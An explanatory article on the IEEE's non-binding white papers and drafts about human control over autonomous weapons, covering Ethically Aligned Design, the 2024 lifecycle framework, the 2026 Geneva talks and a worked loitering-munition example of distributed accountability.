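# IEEE standards work on human control and decision-making in autonomous weapons

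## What the IEEE has published on autonomous weapons, and its status

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association that also writes technical standards, including those for Wi-Fi. Since 2016 its committees and expert groups have published a series of documents on how people can keep control of weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The most recent, *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (2024), is a white paper on the lifecycle of a military system, from the decision whether to build it to its review and retirement. None of these documents is a standard, so nobody can certify a weapon against them.

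### Autonomous weapons and human control

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The person who launches an AWS may know what kind of target it will look for, and where, but not which object it will hit or when. Phalanx and Iron Dome, two of the examples in the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), intercept incoming missiles and shells automatically once a crew has switched them on. A drone that a pilot steers onto a vehicle by video link is not an AWS. Neither is software that recommends targets to a commander who then decides, although it raises some of the same worries. IEEE publications use a broader term, autonomous and intelligent systems (AIS), which covers both these decision aids and weapons.

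States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit from the University of Southern Denmark, uses the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) definition of weapon systems that select and engage targets without human intervention. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 has a similar definition, but it includes any system that can do this after activation, even when an operator is watching and able to stop it. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes continuing disagreement over the term as the Pentagon pushes AI into its weapons. The IEEE committee on weapons had already observed in 2016 that the lack of clear definitions often served as a reason for not proceeding towards international control.

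"Meaningful human control" is the demand that people understand and influence an attack enough to be responsible for it. The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase to the debate in 2013, and many states and campaigners have since adopted it. It also appears in the title of the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, a November 2026 appeal to states. There is no agreed measure of how much control is enough. The AutoPractices team prefers to speak of human agency, meaning that a person must be able to understand a system and reasonably foresee its effects, deliberate and decide in time, and act in a way that changes how the system is used. This is more specific than "meaningful", but it leaves open how well someone must foresee the effects and how many seconds count as "in time".

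The United States avoids the phrase. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgment well before an attack, by choosing the weapon, the area and the time limit, and the word "appropriate" allows the required level to vary between systems. The directive does not require a person to approve an attack before the system can carry it out, an arrangement known as a human in the loop.

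American diplomats have defended this wording by arguing, with some merit, that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve whatever the machine proposes has control in one sense but exercises hardly any judgment. Supporters of meaningful human control object that "appropriate" sets no minimum and lets each military assess its own compliance. The dispute over wording reflects a disagreement about law. A treaty that required human control could outlaw weapons that lack it, and the United States and Russia hold that existing law is enough, according to Trends Research and Advisory's *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI*, which also lists "human control" among the terms that remain vague.

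The dispute was still unresolved at the end of 2026, by which time autonomous drones had reportedly killed people. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier, and a Russian drone with no link to an operator that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) said widespread use had not begun. From 16 to 20 November the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states, held a review conference in Geneva. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count midway through the conference, but the convention works by consensus, so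 any party can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces changes to the draft on the last night. At about two in the morning of 21 November it still read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. States now have until 2028 to produce an instrument, whose legal force remains unsettled. The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed the mandate as a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), while Stop Killer Robots called it watered down.

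### Standards, white papers, reports and drafts

The IEEE is not a party to those talks and makes no law. In 2016 it had over 400,000 members in more than 160 countries, and its influence on technology comes largely through the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), which develops and publishes standards. Robohub's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), written by a committee co-chair, describes IEEE SA as the body that gave the world Wi-Fi, or IEEE 802.11. That standard specifies what each device must do, so devices from different makers can connect and engineers can test whether a given device complies.

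An IEEE standard begins when the IEEE SA Standards Board authorises a project. A working group then writes a draft, and a balloting group votes on it. At least three quarters of that group must return a ballot, and at least three quarters of the votes for or against must be in favour. The Standards Board then gives final approval. The word "shall" marks mandatory requirements, and an assessor can check whether a product or process meets each one. Working groups have ten years to revise a standard before the IEEE moves it to inactive status.

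The IEEE's texts on autonomous weapons took other routes.

| Kind of document | Who approves it | Can conformity be judged? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | A balloting group, then the IEEE SA Standards Board | Yes, requirement by requirement |
| White paper | Its authors and IEEE SA as publisher, without a standards ballot | No, it offers analysis and proposals |
| Expert report | The experts who wrote it | No, it offers findings and opinions |
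| Discussion draft | The committees that release it for comment | No, and the text is expected to change |

A document published under the IEEE's name is not necessarily IEEE policy. *A Glossary for Discussion of Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Jordan, Day and Ingram, 2017) includes a disclaimer that its definitions are the informed opinions of committee members and do not represent the views of the IEEE. The glossary accompanied *Ethically Aligned Design*, so the IEEE had not formally endorsed even that project's vocabulary.

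A standard is legally binding only if a government or a contract requires it. Assaad and Hepworth (2025), in *A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI*, nevertheless recommend standards to military developers as an interim substitute where laws and policies do not yet exist. After the result in Geneva, those laws and policies may take a long time to arrive.

### From the 2016 draft to the 2024 white paper

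The IEEE began this work in early 2016 with the IEEE Global Initiative, a programme on the ethics of AI that covered weapons among many other subjects. The programme was meant to produce *Ethically Aligned Design*, recommendations that its committees would revise over several versions, and to suggest new standards projects.

The first version of *Ethically Aligned Design* came out on 13 December 2016, marked "For Public Discussion" on the cover. Committees with more than a hundred members in all had written its eight chapters, and the sixth, "Reframing Autonomous Weapons Systems", recommended that technical organisations accept meaningful human control as beneficial to society. Readers had until 6 March 2017 to comment. The IEEE expected some of the material to enter its formal processes later, and three standards projects were already under way: P7000 on ethical concerns in system design,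 P7001 on transparency and P7002 on data privacy. All three have since become published standards, which shows that the initiative's work could reach a ballot, but none is a standard for weapons. The weapons committee had listed the lack of standards for verifying the design of an autonomous weapons system among the problems it wanted solved.

The second draft followed in December 2017. More than 250 people contributed to it, according to a summary of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2017). As in the first draft, each chapter set out "Issues" and then "Candidate Recommendations", which were provisional. The executive summary of *Ethically Aligned Design* expresses the hope that these would help national and global policies emerge.

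In 2019 the IEEE and IEEE SA launched the First Edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*. According to the IEEE Robotics & Automation Society's announcement, Raja Chatila, a past president of the society, chaired the initiative, which by then described itself as a community of over 2,000 experts. The First Edition was no longer a draft, but it had still not gone through a standards ballot.

Work devoted solely to weapons started in 2020, when IEEE SA convened an expert group to examine what happens when engineers try to apply principles for autonomous weapons. Its report, *Ethical and technical challenges in the development, use, and governance of autonomous weapons systems*, describes the difficulties but sets no requirements. The IEEE dates the report to 2021, though some citations give 2022, and describes the group as independent and under IEEE SA auspices. A public consultation followed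 and closed on 7 December 2022.

A successor body, the IEEE SA Research Group on Issues of Autonomy and AI in Defense Systems, wrote the 63-page white paper, which appeared on 4 October 2024. Its full title limits the framework to the lifecycle of AIS in defence applications. Citations of this paper also vary. The AutoPractices team names the Research Group as author, while Assaad and Hepworth cite "Sten Allik et al." Ingvild Bode, a professor of international politics, co-chaired the group, according to the biographical note in her *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025). She also leads the AutoPractices project, which took the white paper's lifecycle model as its foundation, so the project's use of the model is not independent of the group.

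The lifecycle framework dates from 2024, while the date 2020 belongs to the earlier expert group. The two are easy to confuse because the Research Group presents its work as building on that group's report and on *Ethically Aligned Design*. The official description dates *Ethically Aligned Design* to 2019, when the First Edition came out, but links to the second draft.

### The white paper's formal status

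In September 2025, the IEEE's page for *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* carried the label "Published White Paper". Under the working group's other activities, the IEEE listed no active projects and no active, superseded or inactive standards.

Library catalogues can make the white paper look like a standard. IEEE Xplore, the organisation's digital library, lists it under a heading that includes the words "IEEE Standard" and gives its status as "active". These labels reflect how the library files its holdings. "Active" means that the document is current, whether or not it has been balloted.

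There is less evidence for 2026, but it supports the same conclusion. In January the AutoPractices team cited the IEEE's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (2024) as a model that the Research Group had proposed. In March a reseller's catalogue still listed the framework as a white paper, free to download. It had therefore probably not become a standard by then, but the catalogue entry would not show whether a new standards project had begun under another title.

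## Human control at the moment of attack in "Ethically Aligned Design"

The 2016 draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* has a twelve-page chapter on weapons. The IEEE committee that wrote it wanted people to keep "meaningful human control over individual attacks", so the chapter focuses on the seconds and minutes around an attack, what the operator knows and approves, and whether anyone can still stop the weapon. The recommendations range from hardware requirements to judgements about which weapons an engineer should refuse to build.

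### Autonomy as delegated decisions

The committee defined autonomy narrowly, as the delegation of decision-making to a machine, which does not imply free will or consciousness. It compared an autonomous weapon with a chess program. The program's writers have not worked out the right move for every position in advance, so it makes moves that they did not foresee and would often not have chosen. A weapon is autonomous in the same sense if it makes decisions in situations that no person has considered individually. Even a program with fixed rules can meet this definition. Unlike a chess program, however, which has complete information about the board, a weapon works from partial and sometimes deceptive sensor data.

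Delegation can also vary between a weapon's functions. A system may search for targets by itself but leave an operator to choose which ones to attack, or the other way round. It may also be allowed to fire in self-defence whenever it detects an attack on the platform that carries it. The IEEE committee recommended describing precisely how operators and machine share control, because the effect of delegating one function depends on what people can still prevent through the others. A drone that searches alone is less worrying if an operator examines each target before it fires. But if the operator has no other view of the area, the drone's search already determines much of the decision.

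States negotiating in Geneva have instead set a single boundary. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from the UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, provisionally covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A treaty needs such a boundary, but an engineer has to decide which functions a human will check. The boundary is also somewhat unclear. Heather Roff, a researcher quoted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on technology risks, objected to a similar definition because "select" might mean no more than "detect".

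### How long an approval lasts

Even when a human operator approves a weapon's request to fire, the situation may change before the shot and make the approval outdated. The IEEE committee thought a delay of less than a second would probably be acceptable in most cases. It questioned a delay of several minutes but set no limit.

Suppose, for example, that an operator approves an attack on a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second. One second later, the vehicle has moved 15 metres and is probably still on the same stretch of road. After two minutes, it has moved 1,800 metres and may be in a village. A weapon aimed at the original position would miss the vehicle and hit whatever is there now, while a weapon that tracks the vehicle would hit it among people the operator never saw.

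Designers could give each approval an expiry time, but choosing one is hard. If the operator has checked everything within 50 metres of a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second, the vehicle leaves that area in about 3.3 seconds. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second takes about 36 seconds to cover the same distance. Even an approval to attack a parked vehicle can become outdated, because civilians may walk up to it.

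The committee considered two other remedies and saw a difficulty in each. The operator could check the situation again just before the shot, but this adds mental load at a critical time. Or the system could determine whether enough had changed to call off the attack. This would delegate another decision to the machine, and the human approval would then be only as reliable as the machine's assessment of what counts as a significant change. Missing a significant change is worse than calling off an attack needlessly, because the operator can approve a cancelled attack again, but if the system overlooks a school bus, the attack goes ahead.

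*Operationalising human control*, an article on the military education site Grounded Curiosity, describes the problem more generally, arguing that autonomous weapons widen the gap in time, distance and understanding between a decision to use force and its consequences. It also points out that international humanitarian law calls for judgements about the circumstances of a particular attack, which numbers or technical indicators cannot replace. An expiry time could therefore support an operator's judgement, but an attack within the time limit could still be unlawful.

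The IEEE committee also asked how much one approval covers. Permission to attack a target might last indefinitely, or it might run out after a set time or a set amount of ammunition. Suppose the first shot disables a vehicle and its wounded crew climbs out. With an open-ended approval, the weapon could fire again, although humanitarian law protects soldiers who are out of the fight. With a limit of one shot, it would need the operator's approval to fire again. The ICRC has similarly asked how injured soldiers will be spared if no one is there to recognise their condition.

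In practice, one approval can cover much more than one target. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, quoted by Castellanos-Jankiewicz, said of the drone swarm used near Bakhmut, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the selected area. A single human decision covered every target the drones might find. The IEEE committee had recommended that militaries and humanitarian organisations examine different ways of authorising attacks at a joint workshop, and that professional organisations promote the resulting best practices.

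### Design measures

Several of the IEEE committee's proposals would secure evidence. User authentication logs would establish who was at the controls, and an audit trail would let investigators reconstruct what happened. These records are useful only if nobody can alter them after an unlawful attack, so the committee also wanted tamper-proof storage for authorisation signals, built to open designs that outsiders can audit. It took this idea from Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, who in 2013 proposed ways of checking compliance with a future treaty on autonomous weapons. A stored signal would prove that someone gave approval, but would not by itself show whether that person understood the situation or pressed the button by reflex.

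Interface design therefore matters as much as the log. The committee asked for interfaces that keep operators aware of the situation and let them question the system's goals, reasons and constraints. Its stated purpose was to make it possible for the user to be culpable for the result. By the same reasoning, an operator whose screen showed too little information would have a defence, and responsibility might shift to the people who designed or bought the system.

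The committee wanted the interlock, the hardware that prevents the weapon from firing without a person's approval, to be built into the weapon's working hardware. A technician may be able to bypass a separate interlock and turn a supervised weapon into a fully autonomous one, whereas removing an integrated interlock is likely to disable the weapon too. Safety engineers often prefer protective devices to be independent so that one fault cannot disable everything, and the committee did not discuss this conflict. It claimed only that integration would deter easy modification. Altered software might still imitate an approval signal. The committee also wanted stricter cybersecurity for AWS than for other computer-controlled weapons, to prevent tampering or at least make it detectable.

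Markings would help investigators find out who deployed a weapon. The committee feared that states and armed groups would use AWS, particularly those too small to trace easily, for covert attacks. It wanted identifying marks on the outside and inside of weapons and in their software. This would work best with users who respect the rules, since a covert attacker has reason to remove or forge the marks. For weapons that fall into the wrong hands, the committee suggested research into "cryptographic chain authorization". It did not explain the term, which presumably means a weapon would need valid digital approvals from its chain of command to fire.

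Other measures would limit the damage if control failed. The committee expected that autonomous weapons reacting to each other could escalate a conflict faster than people on either side could understand. It compared the danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within an hour. Its suggestions included limits on magazine size and on the number of platforms in a team. Ten drones with one warhead each can make at most ten strikes, whatever their software does. The committee also proposed "circuit breakers", the stock exchanges' term for automatic trading halts, but did not specify what would trigger them. Circuit breakers would probably depend on adversaries having a way to communicate, which the committee also recommended, because an army that paused while its opponent kept firing would be at a disadvantage.

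### The ethical argument

The IEEE committee did not think that good design could make every autonomous weapon acceptable. Its argument against weapons beyond meaningful human control has three premises:

1. Autonomy in selecting targets, attacking and self-defence takes people out of those decisions.
2. This harms humanity. Conflicts can escalate before commanders have time to calm them, a few people can launch attacks with very large numbers of weapons, and governments can carry out illegal orders that human soldiers might refuse.
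3. Professional codes commit engineers to benefiting humanity, and should cover what engineers build as well as how they behave.

The committee concluded that it is unethical to design or develop autonomous weapons systems beyond meaningful human control if they are intended for offensive use or expected to kill people.

It gave a separate argument against anti-personnel weapons:

1. Some actions should require the consent of several people or levels of command, and AWS make it easier to bypass them.
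2. An organisation that values respect for persons and the avoidance of harm cannot consistently create autonomous weapons that target human beings.

The committee concluded from this that designing AWS for use against people is unethical. Any weapon meant for that purpose must leave its critical functions to a human operator, for example through a hardware interlock.

On its own, the premise about avoiding harm would also rule out rifles and the supervised weapons that the committee was prepared to accept. Supervised weapons differ from the forbidden ones because a person decides on the attack. The argument therefore depends on the claim that this decision has moral value, or at least prevents wrongful killing, which the committee asserted more than it defended. Its argument against weapons beyond human control depends more on predictions, and would be much weaker if autonomous weapons turned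 out to reduce harm.

The committee also rejected any use of predictive or anticipatory AWS against people, even in "preventive self-defense". It wanted a commander to be present and aware of events on the ground when deploying semi-autonomous weapons or defensive weapons against objects. Taken literally, this would rule out many remote operations, where the commander may be thousands of kilometres away. The committee was more lenient towards engineers working on systems that help people decide, and allowed that this purpose might justify their research.

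### Phalanx and Iron Dome

Defensive systems such as Phalanx and Iron Dome are a difficult case for this position because they detect, evaluate and respond to a threat within seconds. The IEEE committee itself acknowledged that, once these systems are on, operators can hardly exercise meaningful supervisory control except by deciding when to switch them off.

According to the ICRC (2019), someone who supervises an autonomous system needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene and a means of doing so, such as a communication link or physical controls. A crew that can switch off its system has the means, and good displays may provide the awareness, but time is the problem. For example, a hypothetical missile flying at 300 metres per second and detected 3 kilometres away would arrive in ten seconds. The crew would have to notice an error, understand it and react before then. If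 each interception counts as an attack, the crew does not have meaningful control over individual attacks.

The committee made an exception for these systems because they intercept fast inanimate objects. It allowed an informed commander on the spot to deploy defensive weapons against objects. This is reasonable, because destroying a shell in flight does not normally kill anyone, while waiting for approval might. But people exercise the remaining control mostly through earlier choices, such as where to place the system and when to switch it on, before they know which missile will come.

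The exception also depends on correct identification, because an aircraft is an object with a crew. Similarly, a weapon that hunts tanks attacks objects and kills the soldiers inside. The committee's judgement against weapons beyond meaningful human control covers such a weapon, since its makers expect it to kill people, but a ban on anti-personnel weapons alone might not. Article 36 (2019) reports that the word "lethal" created a related uncertainty in the Geneva talks about whether states were concerned only with anti-personnel weapons. The organisation argued for prohibiting autonomous weapons systems from targeting people, citing ethical considerations and growing concern about algorithmic bias.

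### Whether autonomy could reduce harm

Some roboticists expect autonomous weapons to save lives. Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot feels no fear or anger and does not need to protect itself, so it could wait longer before firing at someone who might be a civilian. If Arkin is right, refusing to build such weapons could lead to more deaths. In 2016 the IEEE committee discussed the advantage of faster decisions, but not the possibility of fewer wrongful deaths. Its point about illegal orders is still relevant to Arkin's argument, because a robot without fear or anger also lacks the conscience that leads some soldiers to refuse an order.

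The ICRC (2026) replied in an August advocacy paper that civilians have not fared better in today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts and have suffered "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". This is a good reason to doubt that advanced weapons protect civilians by themselves. It is weaker evidence against Arkin, because he compared a future robot with a soldier in the same situation, while these wars differ in many ways besides their technology.

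Other objections do not depend on the number of deaths. The central claim of ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a blog post of 3 December, is that machines should not decide who lives or dies. The post calls for a renewed effort towards a specific prohibition on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. If its claim is a matter of principle, it applies even to a machine that makes fewer mistakes than a soldier, but it will not convince people who judge weapons only by their results. ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), an earlier post on the same blog, adds a concern about fairness, that automated force will fall hardest on those least able to build or resist it.

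The December post appeared less than two weeks after the Geneva conference, where states had agreed only on a weak mandate. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had complained in August that states had not addressed anti-personnel autonomous weapons, although their draft contained useful elements on meaningful human control. The ICRC recommends banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and strictly restricting all others. In a March paper on humanitarian law, the ICRC (2026) compared this with the history of anti-personnel landmines, which states first restricted and later prohibited. The comparison is apt because the victim sets off a mine and no person chooses the moment or the target. The IEEE committee had taken a similar position to the ICRC's ten years earlier, rejecting autonomous weapons against people but leaving room for defensive systems.

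### The 2017 draft and the First Edition

The weapons chapter grew to eighteen pages in the draft of December 2017. Its opening recommendations still call for audit trails, engineers who understand the implications of their work, and suitable professional codes. They also call for learning systems that explain their decisions to operators, clearly identifiable responsible human operators, and autonomous functions whose behaviour operators can predict. The 2016 chapter had already mentioned explanation and predictability, so these changes are largely a matter of emphasis. The demand for identifiable operators makes responsibility more explicit, since an audit trail is of limited use if it leads to a team in which nobody was clearly in charge. The IEEE invited comments on this draft as well, and its *EADv2 Feedback* reproduces them with only fonts and spacing standardised.

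The First Edition of 2019 has eleven chapters, none of them about weapons. In the acknowledgements, the IEEE initiative explained that it had been unable "for timing reasons" to include the chapters of three committees, which covered autonomous weapons, extended reality, and the safety of artificial general intelligence. The initiative thanked Peter Asaro, who led the weapons committee, and left open the possibility of publishing that committee's chapter later, in *Ethically Aligned Design* or elsewhere, once the chapter had completed its review and the IEEE had accepted it. The explanation does not mention any disagreement over the chapter's conclusions.

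The First Edition makes general recommendations on human control. Under the principle of human rights, the IEEE initiative wrote that AIS "should always be subordinate to human judgment and control", and it listed the Geneva Conventions among the texts that set out those rights. In the executive summary, it asked governments and industry to identify decisions that people should never delegate to such systems, but it named none, not even the decision to kill. The examples of systems covered by the general principles include care robots, driverless cars and medical diagnosis systems, but not weapons. The IEEE's detailed advice on approvals, interlocks and anti-personnel weapons is only in the drafts, which may be why the IEEE description of the 2024 white paper links to the 2017 draft.

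## Human decisions across a weapon's lifecycle in the 2024 framework

By the time an operator decides whether to approve an attack, other people have already chosen what the weapon can recognise, what appears on the operator's screen and whether anyone can call the weapon back. The IEEE's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (2024), a non-binding white paper, covers these choices as well as the attack itself. The IEEE Research Group wanted to identify the technical considerations that legal compliance requires, guide ethical discussion, and determine who is responsible and accountable at every point in a military system's lifecycle.

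### Nine stages and five continuing activities

The Research Group divided the lifecycle into nine stages. The AutoPractices Project reproduces them in its toolkit and adds advice on who should act at each stage and how. This advice draws on surveys, interviews and workshops with 49 specialists. In the table, the stage names and order come from the IEEE, while the people, decisions and concerns come from the toolkit.

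| Stage | Who mainly acts | What they decide | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Before system development | Political and strategic decision-makers | Whether to build the system, for what purpose and within what limits | Legal and ethical acceptability, level of risk, loss of human skills |
| 2. Research and development | Designers, researchers and developers | Training data, interface, ways for people to intervene | Biased or poisoned data, too much information on the screen, nudging |
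| 3. Procurement and acquisition | Military procurement officials | Whether a product fits the original purpose | Suppliers' priorities, dependence on one company |
| 4. Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Engineers, computer scientists, legal and ethical advisers | Test scenarios and measures, whether the system passes | Unusual situations, whether users can make lawful decisions with the information they get |
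| 5. Considering the human: education, training and human-system integration | Officials who design and carry out training | What people must learn and practise | Too much or too little trust in the system, fatigue |
| 6. Political and strategic considerations | Political decision-makers and military officials | Whether the system suits the conflict and the adversary | Escalation, proliferation, easier resort to force |
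| 7. Operational-level command and control | Commanders | Where, when and under what restrictions to deploy | Use outside the expected conditions, excessive speed |
| 8. Tactical employment | Commanders and operators | Whether to start, approve, override or stop an attack | Malfunctions, uncritical approval, missing records |
| 9. Review, reuse and/or retire | Commanders with experience of the system, advised by other experts | Whether to keep, update, pause or discontinue the system | Whether its use met legal and ethical conditions |

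The stages are only partly in chronological order. The Research Group noted that some stages must follow one another but many overlap. Political considerations come sixth, for example, although a government should think about escalation before anyone builds a prototype and again when a war begins. The AutoPractices Project discusses stages 7 and 8 together because they share many practices, although a headquarters that assigns weapons to an area makes a different decision from the crew that launches one.

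Five activities continue through all nine stages:

1. evaluating legal, ethical and policy concerns
2. settling responsibility and accountability, and passing on knowledge
3. considering the human, through training, education and human-system integration
4. testing, monitoring, updating and maintaining the system
5. assessing risks

Testing and training are therefore continuing activities as well as stages. This suits software, because an update can make earlier test results obsolete and a new interface may require new training. Some systems also keep learning from data they collect in the field. A participant in the AutoPractices project described this as "tiny AI lifecycles" at the point of use.

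Ongoing legal evaluation would also change current practice. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a legal review of new weapons, known as an Article 36 review. Militaries typically carry out this review late in acquisition, when the design is expensive to change. A lawyer who joins before development can object while engineers are still deciding what the weapon should recognise.

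### A loitering munition, from proposal to review

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Operators usually approve the attack, according to *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, but reports from Ukraine describe loitering munitions that use force without approval in the final phase. In an invented example, a munition with image recognition hits a tractor and kills the farmer driving it. People at the first eight stages make decisions that lead up to the strike, and those at the ninth review it afterwards.

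Before development, a defence ministry asks for a weapon that can destroy armoured vehicles despite radio jamming. Officials decide that the munition should continue its final dive if it stops receiving commands. They could have required it to turn away and crash in open ground, but some munitions would then be lost to jamming.

Engineers then train the recognition software on 50,000 images, nearly all from a desert range. Only 200 show farm machinery. The AutoPractices Project recommends recording such gaps and making sure people read the record, because a system trained in one region may not work in another. These engineers mention the desert in a technical annex. They also design a screen that shows a close-up of the target, labelled "armoured vehicle", without the surrounding field.

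Procurement officials accept the supplier's summary of its own tests without asking for the annex, which could reveal the gap, and they order a cheaper camera than the one the engineers used. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) warn in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* that requirements can differ between design and contract negotiation, and that the resulting changes may create vulnerabilities.

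The military's testers show the software 500 armoured and 500 civilian vehicles. It classifies 98% of each group correctly, so it raises 490 correct alarms and 10 false ones. In a farming district with 10 armoured and 490 civilian vehicles, the same error rates would produce about 10 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so half the alarms would be wrong. The testers report 98% accuracy, and nobody asks how many civilian vehicles the munition will encounter.

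In training, operators practise on 30 recorded attacks, and the label is correct in all of them. This teaches them that checking the label wastes time. The AutoPractices team recommends including ambiguous cases and failures, so that operators also practise disagreeing with the system.

A year later, the war moves to farmland. Ministers understand the munition to be 98% accurate and approve its use there without ordering new tests. The regional headquarters assigns it to a district that civilians have left, according to a month-old report. Some farmers have since returned for the harvest.

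When the munition finds a target, the operator has eight seconds to respond. The close-up shows a dark, muddy shape, and the operator approves the attack. Three seconds before impact, the video shows a man in a cab. The operator presses the abort button, but jamming blocks the command, and the munition continues its dive as the ministry specified.

The log records that the operator approved the strike. If the reviewers stop there, they may punish the operator and return the munition to service, where it could hit another tractor. Conn and colleagues want investigations like those that follow a mid-air collision, which cover an aircraft's entire lifecycle because the primary failure may have occurred long before the crash. Investigators who reviewed the munition's lifecycle this way would find the missing images, the unrepresentative test and the ministry's rule about lost commands.

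Some of these decisions contributed more to the farmer's death than others. If the ministry had required the munition to turn away, he would have lived despite everyone else's mistakes. Better training might have saved him, while the cheaper camera may have made no difference. For each decision, the reviewers would have to ask what would probably have happened if it had been made differently.

### Conn and Bode's argument for early accountability

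In an October 2025 article, *Establishing Human Responsibility and Accountability at Early Stages of the Lifecycle*, Ariel Conn and Ingvild Bode argue that people have clearer control early in the lifecycle, so accountability should extend to the decisions they make then. The AutoPractices Project, to which both belong, cites the article to support setting boundaries early. The project team adds that senior commanders may think they have more agency than earlier decisions have left them.

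An exercise that Conn and Bode prepared for a 2024 summit in Seoul shows how this can happen. A swarm of uncrewed underwater vehicles looks for possible targets and reports to human operators. Before development, planners choose whether the vehicles will send only data selected by their software or send everything, and the operators later have to work within that choice. Selective reporting gets information to operators sooner, but they cannot notice what the software has left out. Sending everything may cause delays because bandwidth is limited, so operators may see the decisive image too late.

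Early decision-makers have more time and more alternatives. The ministry in the tractor case could have debated its rule for months, while the operator had eight seconds. But early decision-makers know less about any particular attack. The engineers could foresee that their software might mistake tractors for armoured vehicles, though not when or where. Blame normally depends on what a person could foresee as well as what they could change, so the case for holding people at these stages accountable is strongest when they knew of a general danger and neither reduced nor reported it. An engineer who documented the missing images and asked for more would have a good defence.

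Holding so many people accountable risks what political theorists call the problem of many hands. If fifty people each contributed a little to the farmer's death, each can blame the other forty-nine. Conn and colleagues address this with a "chain of responsibility", in which everyone who interacts with a system has a duty to take reasonable care that their own activities are safe. After an incident, investigators look for breaches of this duty. One person's breach does not excuse another's, so holding engineers responsible does not reduce the commander's responsibility. The model works less well if everyone acted reasonably and the strike resulted from a combination of small risks that no one was expected to see as a whole.

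Assaad and Hepworth propose that militaries name a responsible person for each continuing activity at each stage. In the full IEEE framework, which has five activities and nine stages, this would require 45 assignments, possibly to 45 people who are each responsible for only one part. Someone also needs to be accountable for the whole weapon. Shanahan (2025) points out in *The Need for A Lifecycle Approach to AI-Enhanced Autonomy* that US Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. An official who approves fielding could be accountable for the weapon's combined risks.

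Control early in the lifecycle cannot replace control over the attack, because some of the relevant facts do not exist until the time of the attack. Humanitarian law requires an assessment of the civilian harm to expect from the particular attack, and no ministry knows years in advance who will be in the area. Control over the attack also depends on early decisions. The operator in the example recognised the mistake with three seconds left but could do nothing about it because of a rule that predated the weapon.

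Lifecycle arguments can, however, make weaker control at the moment of attack seem acceptable. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, expects people to become less able to intervene during operations, and gives this as a reason for a rigorous lifecycle approach. He also wants commanders to know whether they can recall or divert a weapon after launch, and opposes using advanced AI systems for the first time in combat. These precautions are sensible, but they don't give commanders a way to stop a weapon that can't be recalled.

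### Who has taken up the framework

The AutoPractices toolkit is the fullest use of the framework. It builds on a 2025 article by Bode, Anna Nadibaidze, Tom Watts and Qiaochu Zhang about human agency across the lifecycle. The AutoPractices Project arranged 49 of the toolkit's 54 sets of practices by the IEEE's nine stages. The other five, which include training and cybersecurity, apply across the whole lifecycle.

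Conn and colleagues combined the framework with the chain of responsibility to propose two kinds of database. A public, international one would list autonomous capabilities, such as facial recognition, with their known risks. Developers would keep a more detailed one for each military system, recording its components, the risks at each stage and the people responsible. For a weapon that recognises faces, the first question is whether anyone needs to target individuals at all. Testers would later ask whether the system can detect that a person is wounded or surrendering.

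This proposal covers capabilities rather than autonomous weapon systems (AWS) as a class. Conn and colleagues argue that autonomy in route planning is generally uncontroversial, while a decision aid outside the usual definitions of AWS may greatly increase civilian deaths. That is a good argument for examining more than AWS, but a less persuasive one against treating AWS as a category, since a treaty could prohibit some weapons while militaries assess the capabilities of all the others.

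Assaad and Hepworth credit the IEEE framework but reduce its nine stages to four: plan, design, develop and deploy. They keep three of the five continuing activities, those covering legal and policy requirements, the human, and risk. They leave out ethics, which they consider too broad and subjective to define for their purposes. The shorter model is easier to apply, but it has no separate stage for political decisions or for review and retirement. In the tractor case, it would give less prominence to the ministers' decision to send the munition to farmland. Leaving out ethics also matters there, because the rule about lost commands could be a bad one even if it met every written requirement.

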